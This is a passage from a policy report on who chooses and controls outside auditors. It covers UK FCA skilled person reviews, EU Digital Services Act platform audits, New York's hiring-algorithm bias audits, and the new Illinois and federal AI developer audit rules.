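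## Does it help if the regulator appoints and directs the auditor?

The UK's FCA can order a skilled person review, in which an outside expert reports to it on a financial firm. The FCA decides what the expert examines, can choose the expert, has the right to see drafts, and makes the firm pay. These powers give it much more control than the FTC had over Facebook's early assessments. But the FCA usually lets the firm choose the expert. Regulators can also make an audit too narrow, as a large compensation scheme set up by the FCA's predecessor shows.

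### How a skilled person review works

The power comes from section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Before using it, the FCA normally discusses with the firm whether a review is the best option, who should do it and what it is likely to cost. It then sets the purpose, scope and deadline in writing. The expert may be an accountant, a lawyer, a consultant or someone with technical skills. There are two ways to appoint one:

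| | The firm appoints | The FCA appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The firm proposes an expert, and the FCA approves that choice or nominates someone else | The FCA chooses, sometimes after a tender |
| Contract and payment | The firm signs the contract and pays | The FCA signs the contract and charges the firm |
| Report | Normally reaches the FCA through the firm | Goes straight to the FCA |

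According to *Reports by skilled persons*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, the FCA considers whether a proposed expert has the right skills, can meet the deadline and has any conflict of interest. It also considers whether the expert has "enough detachment", given any professional or commercial relationship with the firm. This is broader than the OCC's test in the foreclosure review, which covered only a consultant's own past foreclosure work. But the FCA's test relies on judgment and doesn't ban any relationship outright. The FCA may approve the firm's own financial auditor if that saves money.

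The FCA keeps a panel of expert firms, covering 12 subject areas, for reviews that it contracts itself. A company that appoints its own expert can choose from the panel or propose someone else, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*.

The FCA's rules on drafts address part of the problem that New York's regulator uncovered. A firm that appoints the expert can normally comment in writing before the report goes to the FCA, but the contract should let the FCA obtain any draft that the firm has seen, along with the expert's working papers. The contract must waive the expert's duty of confidentiality to the firm where that duty would keep information from the FCA, and must require the expert to tell the FCA if they suspect a serious breach of the rules. The firm can't change the compulsory terms without the FCA's consent, and the FCA can enforce them itself.

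Under these rules, the FCA could have obtained the PwC draft that the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi wanted changed. But it would have had to ask for the draft, and its guidance says that in most cases it won't need an expert's source data, documents or working papers. The right to see drafts will discourage bad edits only if firms think the FCA might use it.

### Why the FCA seldom appoints the expert

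The FCA appointed the expert in 5 of the 31 reviews ordered in 2025/26, but the share varied by quarter. It appointed the expert in 3 of the 11 reviews ordered between October and December 2025 (*Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q3*) and in none of the 4 ordered between January and March 2026 (*Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q4*). Firms appointed the experts for all 8 reviews ordered between April and June 2026.

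Insurance is an exception. The FCA (2026) disclosed in response to a freedom of information request that it had contracted the expert itself in 6 of 9 insurance reviews in 2024/25 and 3 of 7 in 2025/26. In all other sectors combined, it did so in only 2 of 24 reviews in 2025/26. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the insurance figures show that direct appointment can be routine.

The rulebook gives three examples of when the FCA might appoint the expert: the report is urgent, the matter is sensitive, or several firms need the same report. A firm's interest in finding a lenient expert is not on the list, although "sensitive" could cover it. The FCA is probably reluctant to appoint experts directly partly because it then has to follow public procurement law, sometimes run a tender, and recover the money from the firm.

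Firms' own objection is about cost. The regulator gained the power to appoint experts directly in April 2013, and a month later the law firm HSF Kramer (2013) complained that firms had little assurance about costs under the guidance. An expert hired by the firm would be expected to warn it if the work was going over budget, but the guidance did not cover how costs would be controlled for an expert the regulator hired. The worry is reasonable, because a regulator that chooses the expert but doesn't pay the bill has less reason to keep costs down.

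The little evidence available does not show excessive costs. Insurance firms spent about £3.1 million on skilled person reviews in 2024/25, out of £44.7 million across all sectors, even though the FCA appointed most of the experts for that year's new insurance reviews. But insurance reviews may be smaller than those in other sectors.

### The hedging products scheme

Between 2001 and 2011, British banks sold thousands of small businesses interest-rate hedging products, contracts meant to protect borrowers if interest rates rose. In a typical contract, a business with a variable-rate loan swapped its changing interest payments for fixed ones. But when rates fell sharply in 2008, businesses had to keep paying the old, higher rate or pay a large fee to end the contract.

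In 2012 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), negotiated a compensation scheme with nine banks. The FCA's non-executive directors later commissioned John Swift, a barrister, to investigate how the regulator had handled it. His team received about a million documents (Swift, *Lessons Learned Review*, 2021).

Each bank hired a skilled person, whom the FSA vetted for competence, capacity and independence. The bank then judged its past sales against nine standards and decided what compensation to offer. It could not send out a decision until the skilled person agreed with it.

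The scheme worked fairly well for the customers it covered. The banks paid over £2.2 billion, and most of the contracts they examined ended in a full refund or a switch to a simpler product. Swift judged the outcomes fair overall and thought the regulator deserved considerable credit.

The arrangement resembled the US foreclosure review, in which banks also hired reviewers whom the regulators had vetted. One likely reason for the better result is that the FSA set common standards and piloted them on 10 to 50 cases at each of the largest banks before the main review. One standard required the bank to have explained clearly what it would cost to leave the contract early, and 70% of sales at RBS failed it. Such a concrete standard left the bank and the skilled person less room for leniency. The FSA had assumed in early 2012 that about 5% of sales broke the rules, but the pilot found breaches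 in more than 90%.

### How the regulator narrowed the scheme

The scheme's biggest failing was its scope, for which the FSA was responsible. In a draft agreement of June 25, 2012, the FSA proposed a review of sales to all the customers its rules protected most, except sales of the most complex product to "sophisticated" customers. Some of the banks asked it to exclude sophisticated customers from the whole scheme, and the FSA had agreed by the time it announced the deal four days later.

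A business counted as sophisticated if it met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million, or more than 50 employees. The thresholds came from the company law rules on which companies need a statutory audit, and one of the banks appears to have suggested them. They measured size, which is a poor guide to financial knowledge. A hotel with 60 staff and a turnover of £7 million would have counted as sophisticated even if its owner had never heard of an interest-rate swap.

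A bank could also exclude a smaller business by showing that the business had understood the product, but a larger business could not get into the scheme by proving that it hadn't understood what it bought.

The FSA later made the test more complicated, and the scheme excluded 10,577 of 30,784 sales, about a third. Nobody had consulted the customers, and Swift found no record of why the FSA had agreed to the banks' request. The officials involved could not explain the decision to him.

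The FCA told Swift that a voluntary agreement required trade-offs and that the FSA had been in a weak bargaining position. This argument has some merit, because eligible customers probably got a better deal than they would have through the courts. But the need to compromise does not explain why the FSA chose this test, and its rules gave the excluded customers the same protection as the others.

The excluded sales were outside the scope of the skilled persons' work, so they could not have fixed this even if they had been more independent or the FSA had appointed them all itself. When the regulator sets the scope, companies have a reason to lobby the regulator instead of the auditor. The Treasury also had an interest, as the main shareholder in two of the four largest banks involved. Swift saw some evidence that the Treasury had tried to influence the FSA on the scheme's cost and on who was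 eligible, but he concluded that the FSA made its own decisions.

The scheme also did not investigate why the banks had mis-sold the products. In its response to the review, the FCA attributed the mis-selling to product design, incentives and sales controls. A review of individual sales could lead to compensation without anyone examining the bonuses that had encouraged staff to make those sales.

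### Who made the decisions

The FSA originally planned for skilled persons to decide each case, but changed the plan shortly before the agreement. Instead, the bank decided each case and the skilled person reviewed the decision, much as an auditor does in an attestation engagement. This mattered most when the bank had to judge what a customer would have bought if the sale had been proper. A skilled person might have accepted the bank's answer as reasonable even if they would have reached a different one.

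Customers had little chance to object. Skilled persons attended customers' meetings with the bank only as silent observers, and there was no independent appeal. The Court of Appeal later confirmed that customers could not seek judicial review of a skilled person's decisions, as they could with a public body's.

The regulator's oversight also weakened over time. It had expected the banks to finish within 6 to 12 months, but the work took about three years, and the regulator left oversight to a small team that had not helped design the scheme. The FCA received monthly figures that could have helped it find out why outcomes differed between banks, but Swift found no sign of systematic analysis or of regular sampling of cases across banks. The team did intervene on some problems. For example, it pressed banks to offer simpler replacement products when there was no clear evidence that the customer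 would have chosen a complicated one.

Swift recommended that skilled persons make the decisions in any future scheme, that customers have a right of appeal, and that the FCA or a "Super Skilled Person" compare results across firms. The FCA told him it would now generally consider an independent appeal important.

His own report also raised the question of who may influence a draft, because the FCA had commissioned the review, was its subject, and commented extensively on two drafts. The trade publication Credit Strategy reports that Simon Bishop, a partner at the law firm Hausfeld, found it "troubling" that the FCA had persuaded Swift to soften his conclusions. The FCA replied that people facing criticism normally get a chance to respond, and that the final report was up to Swift. He printed many of the FCA's objections with his answers, so readers can judge those exchanges, but they can't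 judge the passages he changed or removed.

### Data protection and online safety

Other UK regulators now have similar powers. Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, require an organization to commission and pay for a report by an "approved person". The Commissioner can specify the report's subject, contents, form and deadline. At Larkfield, the hypothetical payments company, a regulator with this power could have required the auditor to include deletion requests made by phone and letter, but only if the regulator knew about them.

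The Commissioner has less control than the FCA over who writes the report. The organization nominates someone, and the Commissioner must approve that person if they are suitable. The Commissioner can choose someone else only if the nominee is unsuitable or the organization misses the deadline. The FCA can appoint its own expert from the start.

The ICO has had the new power since February 5, 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. In a June 2026 update to its publication *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), the ICO said it aimed to publish final guidance before using its new powers, but would use them sooner if a very serious case required it. It does not appear to have ordered a report yet.

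Ofcom, the communications regulator, can use skilled persons to examine online platforms that may be breaking the law or are at risk of doing so. The one situation in which it must appoint the expert itself, rather than let the platform choose, is when it is considering a technology notice under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Such a notice can require a platform to use approved software to detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Ofcom must first obtain the expert's report, which helps it decide whether to issue the notice and what to put in it.

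That procedure was not ready for use in 2025 because the government first had to set minimum accuracy standards for the software. Ofcom (2025) planned to send its advice on them by April 2026. Ofcom does not appear to have used its wider skilled person power either, so neither law yet provides evidence on whether the FCA's model works outside finance.

### Boeing's monitor

In the United States, prosecutors sometimes settle a criminal case on the condition that the company pays for a monitor, an outsider who watches its compliance for several years. Monitors tend to have wider access than auditors. But the company usually negotiates the terms of the monitoring with the prosecutors, and it often proposes the candidates from whom they choose.

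Boeing's case shows how much those terms can change. In July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the US government over its 737 MAX aircraft, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. Under the plea agreement, the Justice Department would choose a monitor for three years, with input from Boeing. That December federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement. He objected to a clause about diversity in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have in choosing the monitor and in the monitor's work.

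In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the prosecution. Under the new agreement, Boeing would hire an "independent compliance consultant" itself, and the consultant would report to the department. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest. He had wanted the court to have more control over the monitor, but the final agreement had no monitor.

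The main change between the two agreements was in who chose the outsider. Boeing would have paid under either, and the government would have received reports under both. Boeing's consultant may turn out to be strict, but the company was free to look for a lenient one. The FCA is in a stronger position than the Justice Department was, because a statute lets it order a review or appoint the expert without the firm's agreement.

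### Did the FTC pressure Twitter's auditor?

A regulator may use its influence over an auditor to get the findings it wants. X Corp., formerly Twitter, accused the FTC of doing this to Ernst & Young (EY), which was assessing the company's privacy program under a 2022 consent order.

David Roque, the EY partner in charge of the assessment, testified under oath on June 21, 2023 that the FTC had tried to "influence the outcome of the engagement before it had started", according to a letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2023). He also said he had the impression that the agency wanted a report that found deficiencies. The committee's chair, Jim Jordan, a critic of the FTC, was investigating its treatment of Twitter, so the letter highlights the testimony that helped his case. MLex reporter Mike Swift gives a broader account in *Twitter's pitched regulatory battle with US FTC revealed in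 deposition by auditor* (2023). He writes that the 220-page transcript shows both the FTC's pressure on EY and the chaos inside Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.

In July 2023, X asked a federal court to end the order and spare Musk from testifying, arguing that the FTC's investigation had "spiraled out of control and become tainted by bias". Fortune (2023) reports that the government's response described a "chaotic environment" at the company. The FTC had spoken to five former executives and employees who had worked on matters such as security, and the government argued that Musk had first-hand knowledge of how the company was handling data. The investigation had begun before he bought Twitter.

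In November 2023 the judge, Thomas Hixson, ruled that he had no legal power to release X from the order, according to Insurance Journal (2023). He also refused to excuse Musk from testifying. The ruling did not settle whether the FTC had put improper pressure on EY.

In May 2026, X Corp. (2026) then petitioned the FTC itself to reopen the case, describing the security failures behind the original 2011 order as "specific, bounded failures" of a young company. In July, EPIC (2026) and 14 other civil society groups urged the agency to refuse.

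The conditions at Twitter could explain why FTC officials expected a critical report. The officials may also have had good reason to tell EY where to look, and Gray had recommended in 2018 that the FTC explain its expectations to assessors before they start work. But telling an auditor to test whether the company deletes data is different from telling it to find that the company doesn't. Roque's testimony is good evidence that he felt pressure to reach a particular result, though it does not establish that the officials intended to pressure him or that a critical report would have been wrong.

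Twitter, not the FTC, had hired EY. An auditor has more reason to please the regulator if the regulator also controls who gets the work. Only 11 firms carried out the FCA's 31 reviews in 2025/26, and each needs the FCA's approval or an FCA contract to do another. Such a firm might exaggerate problems or avoid criticizing the scope the regulator has set. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

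The Gujarat trial guarded against both kinds of pressure. A lottery assigned auditors to plants, so neither the plant nor the regulator could reward a favorite. Auditors' pay was tied to accuracy, so they risked losing money whether they overstated or understated pollution.

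## What have mandatory audits of online platforms and hiring algorithms shown?

Two laws already require companies to pay for outside audits of algorithmic systems, and both let the company choose the auditor. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers pick job applicants. DSA auditors have reported breaches at most of the platforms they examined, but have often given no verdict on the duties that the regulator was investigating. In New York, few employers seem to have published an audit.

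### How the EU audits work

Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly audit of every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The audit covers many duties, from answering people who report illegal content to assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to public health. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

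The audits will soon cover an AI developer. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. A company's duties start four months after the Commission notifies it, so ChatGPT has not yet had its first audit.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the conditions for independence. The auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are broader than the test in the US foreclosure review. But the ten-year limit is long compared with Gujarat's three years, and a platform can still replace an auditor that gives it a bad result.

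The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how platforms must be audited. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. Platforms must give auditors access to their data, systems and premises, and may not interfere with the choice of samples. However, the regulation leaves auditors to decide what counts as complying with most duties. Zornetta reports that major audit firms objected to this during the consultation, arguing that it would make audits harder to compare and could undermine their independence.

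The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. "Positive with comments" means the platform complies but could do better. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to report how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

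### Who audited whom

The first audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 services:

| Auditor | Services |
|---|---|
| Ernst & Young (EY) | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon's store, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | X |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

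Three accounting firms did 17 of the 19 audits. Zornetta says that many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms, and doubts that accounting firms have the expertise to judge content moderation. Only AliExpress and X changed auditors for the second round (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most complete count. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has a stake in the subject.

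| | Published in late 2024 | Published in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The last row is much higher because one failed duty seems to be enough for a negative overall opinion. *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, puts the first-round figure even higher, at 18 of the 19 services. There is no comparable count for 2026 yet. Some platforms had still not published their documents on December 1, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

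The percentages for individual duties leave out those on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In Zornetta's first-round figures, auditors judged 1,195 duties across the 19 services and gave no verdict on another 110, in 53 cases because the Commission was investigating and in 57 because the evidence was inconclusive. They found the platform partly or wholly non-compliant on 132 duties. Only 39 of those findings were of whole non-compliance, and Booking.com and X accounted for 26 of the 39.

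The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may partly reflect better compliance, but auditors' choices also affected it. X had nine negative conclusions in the first round and none in the second, after it replaced its auditor. Wikipedia kept the same auditor and went from a clean report in the first round to the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. KPMG's method may exaggerate that change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion on each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty within the article.

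### Benchmarks that the platforms wrote

Many DSA duties depend on words such as "timely" and "frequently". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the auditors offered very little interpretation of their own for these words. In its Facebook audit, EY used the text of the law verbatim as its test and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

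Facebook interpreted "without undue delay" in the rules on users' complaints as 72 hours. The law also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Facebook that a definition was too weak. Similarly, in the company's early FTC assessments, PwC tested controls that Facebook had chosen.

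EY's approach has some merit. The delegated regulation requires platforms to give auditors the benchmarks they use, and an accounting firm may not be the right body to decide what a new law means. Publishing the benchmarks also lets outsiders object to them. Holznagel replies that auditors have to assess compliance with the law, which they can't do without interpreting it. He would accept some disagreement between auditors because it would help regulators and courts settle what the law requires.

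The weakness of the approach is clearest in how EY audited the rule that users must be able to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling them. Campaign groups had complained that this choice did not last on Facebook and Instagram. EY had not asked whether the law requires a choice that works in practice, and its reports did not mention the problem.

Auditors were even more cautious about systemic risks. For YouTube, EY inspected the criteria the company used to score each risk, but apparently did not judge for itself how serious the risks were. Platforms must also do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature that could have a critical effect on those risks. Albert found at least three audits in which the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do this assessment, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one.

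EY also stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel thinks these are reasons to examine algorithms rather than exclude them from the audit. He found similar statements in audits by KPMG and Deloitte.

### Duties that the auditors skipped

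EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risk, because the Commission was already investigating Facebook's compliance with them. It was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The reason given is that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

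Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA, which doesn't exempt duties under investigation. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the company's conduct didn't prevent a conclusion. Auditors could seldom reach any conclusion if the possibility of unseen evidence were enough to prevent one. The practice also means that the duties the regulator is most worried about go unaudited.

The European Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024. On December 3, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, but an auditor willing to judge those assessments in 2024 might have raised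 the problem two years earlier.

FTI Consulting did not follow the industry guidance. It judged whether X met its risk duties while the Commission was investigating them, and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on these duties. In one case, X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might eventually interpret the law differently.

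X then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis et al., 2024) had warned that platforms might choose auditors based on how demanding the auditors' benchmarks were. X's switch fits that prediction, although companies can have ordinary reasons for changing auditors, and some EU audit rules require it. Most platforms had no comparable reason to switch, since their auditors had not given them a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

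### X's advertising archive

Very large platforms must keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, which people can search by several criteria at once and researchers can query automatically through an application programming interface (API). FTI's audit gave X a positive conclusion on this duty in 2024, but the European Commission (2025) decided that X had breached it.

The Commission tested the archive itself. Users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, and needed other software to open the results. They also had to wait 200 seconds for a report because X had built in a delay. When the Commission's staff bypassed the delay, the reports arrived in 15 seconds without errors.

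FTI already had much of this evidence but still reached a favorable conclusion. It reported that it had tried to use the API and received an error message about its account's lack of access. It also called the search output "overly challenging for the average user". The Commission considered the failed API test alone to be a sign of a breach.

X argued that the Commission had never issued guidance on how such an archive should work. That might excuse some uncertainty about what "searchable" means, but the law explicitly requires an API. The Commission also found that X had breached its duty to give researchers access to public data. Zornetta notes that FTI had considered X compliant with that duty too. The Commission fined X €120 million for these two breaches and a third concerning its "verified" checkmarks.

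This comparison covers only one platform, which the Commission chose to investigate because it already suspected a problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often audits are wrong. But the platform's auditor was the toughest on systemic risk, which makes it harder to assume that the favorable conclusions in other audits were sound.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than the DSA. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer that uses an automated tool in hiring must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

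The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, or test how well the tool identifies suitable candidates.

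For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a person's decision.

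Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its hiring tool. If recruiters look at a score alongside a résumé and an interview, the employer can decide that the score is only one factor among several and post no audit. It doesn't have to announce or defend this decision. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has a tool that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

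This discretion can also make the published results look better than the typical tool's. Suppose 100 employers use similar software and 20 of them have ratios below 0.8. Those 20 have the most to lose from publishing, so they have the strongest reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them. If they all do so, every published audit will show a ratio of at least 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the posted audits were above that level. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

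The DSA avoids this problem because the Commission decides which services it covers and publishes the list, so anyone can see when an audit is missing. KPMG noticed, for example, that the shopping platform Temu had not published its first report by December 2025.

### Checking the city's checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer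 is using, so the agency can't rely on complaints to find these violations.

The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This was in effect a back-check on the regulator rather than the auditor. It suggests the agency missed most of what a more careful reviewer would notice, even at companies it had looked at. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

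### Whose data, and who tests it again?

Auditors in both places depend heavily on the company for their evidence. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports that auditors in New York struggled to get the data they needed. An auditor who calculates a ratio from a client's spreadsheet can check the arithmetic but may not be able to tell whether the spreadsheet leaves out some applicants.

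EU auditors have a legal right to data, but Zornetta found that they mostly relied on the platforms' existing documents and internal records. They often tested samples, but there was little evidence of independent testing. Few compared a platform's published figures on content moderation with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. This check would have taken little effort, and a mismatch would have revealed an error, although a match would not prove the figures right because the platforms fill in the database themselves.

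Holznagel suggests a stronger test, in which auditors send a platform many reports about illegal content and record how it responds. An evaluation of an earlier German law did something similar. By contrast, EY wrote that in one of its Facebook tests it inspected "a submission" and confirmed that the sender got a receipt.

Readers can also hardly compare the audit reports. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers label paid content and found that the reports documented this same duty in very different ways. Neither law requires anyone to repeat a random sample of the audits. The nearest equivalents are the Commission's tests of X and the Comptroller's review, and both found failures that the first check had passed or missed.

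### Where the EU auditors did find breaches

The EU audits have still produced far more criticism than PwC's assessments of Facebook did. Most of this criticism concerns duties that an auditor can check against a record. In the second round, the duty platforms failed most often was to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. KPMG counted negative conclusions on this duty in 43% of the audit reports. Auditors also found that some platforms had published summaries of their terms late or had not translated the terms into every EU language. Zornetta found that first-round auditors had identified material inaccuracies in the transparency disclosures of nearly all the platforms.

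An auditor risks little by reporting such faults, because a platform can usually fix them without changing its business. This may be partly why these faults dominate the reports. But the law also gives auditors something definite to look for, and a missing translation is hard to dispute.

FTI's work on Pornhub is an exception. The DSA requires platforms to protect minors but leaves much open about how. Pornhub refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected the argument in 2026 and found Pornhub non-compliant for the second year in a row. The company could lose much of its audience by complying, yet it had kept FTI as its auditor after the first negative finding.

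## Who controls the audits that new AI laws require?

Under the main 2026 US laws and bills on AI audits, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers. California will register AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of large developers. It would also require the very largest to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body the government has licensed to assess them.

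The table draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced. For California, it uses the enacted texts of *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) from CalMatters.

| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer chooses, without state approval | Developer chooses, without federal approval | Developer chooses a licensed body | Company chooses whether to have an audit, and from 2029 must use a registered auditor |
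| Payment | Developer pays, and the fee may not depend on results | Same as Illinois | Left to regulations | Company pays, and an IVO may not accept a fee that depends on results |
| Scope | Compliance with the developer's framework and related duties | Compliance with the framework | Whether safeguards are adequate | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| Evidence | Necessary materials, but the developer may restrict notes and copies | Adds staff and systems, with the same restrictions | Unredacted access, with narrow security limits | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps |
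| Report | Goes to the developer, which redacts it for the state and the public | Similar, but a federal official appears to get the full version | Goes to the government and developer at the same time | Goes to the company, which need not publish it |
| Checks on the auditor | None specified | None specified | License, and repeat assessments if officials order them | Registry and misconduct reports |

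### An audit of the developer's own rules

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is its own set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

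The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles the risks of using models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards.

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that answers more than 40% of a set of expert questions about pathogens. A new model scores 38%, and the company releases it. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed its rule, but does not have to assess whether 40% is a safe limit. If the company raises the limit to 60% the next year, the auditor checks compliance with the new limit.

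PwC's assessments of Facebook had the same weakness, since Facebook chose the controls that PwC tested. Illinois improves on this by requiring developers to publish their frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it loosens a rule.

The audit goes beyond the framework to test compliance with a whole section of the act, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A determined auditor could use that ban to examine the evidence behind a developer's public safety claims, but an auditor could also just ask managers whether the claims are true. The act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or only limited assurance.

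A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6% of yearly revenue. The penalty may still encourage developers to make fewer or vaguer promises, because such a framework is harder to break.

### Hiring an auditor in Illinois

A developer can choose any auditor with "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on what the audit finds.

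These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, and they ban a bonus for a clean report. They do little about the auditor's interest in being rehired the next year. The act does not limit how many years an auditor may serve or bar its staff from later taking jobs with the developer. A developer can also replace an auditor that criticizes it, as platforms can under the DSA.

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". A shareholding clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract does, or a deal in which an accounting firm sells the developer's AI tools to its own clients. The DSA is stricter on this point, because it also restricts auditors that sell the platform other services.

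Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. Those fees will not pay for the audits, so each developer will negotiate the price of its own audit.

### Reading without taking notes

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may insist that the auditor read the material on its premises. It has good reasons to be careful, because a description of how to get around a model's safeguards could be dangerous if it leaked, and an audit firm's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's.

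The restrictions also make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work. Suppose an auditor reads 300 test records and concludes that the developer followed its rules. If a regulator later doubts this, the auditor may have no copies to show, leaving the developer with the only evidence. The FTC's 2020 order for Facebook avoided this problem by requiring the assessor to keep its documents.

Developers could also dispute what the word "materials" covers. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, so a developer might argue that the auditor is entitled only to documents. The auditor would then have to rely on what the company had chosen to write down.

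### Can Illinois officials see the full report?

The act gives Illinois officials no right to see the unredacted report. The auditor delivers the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it.

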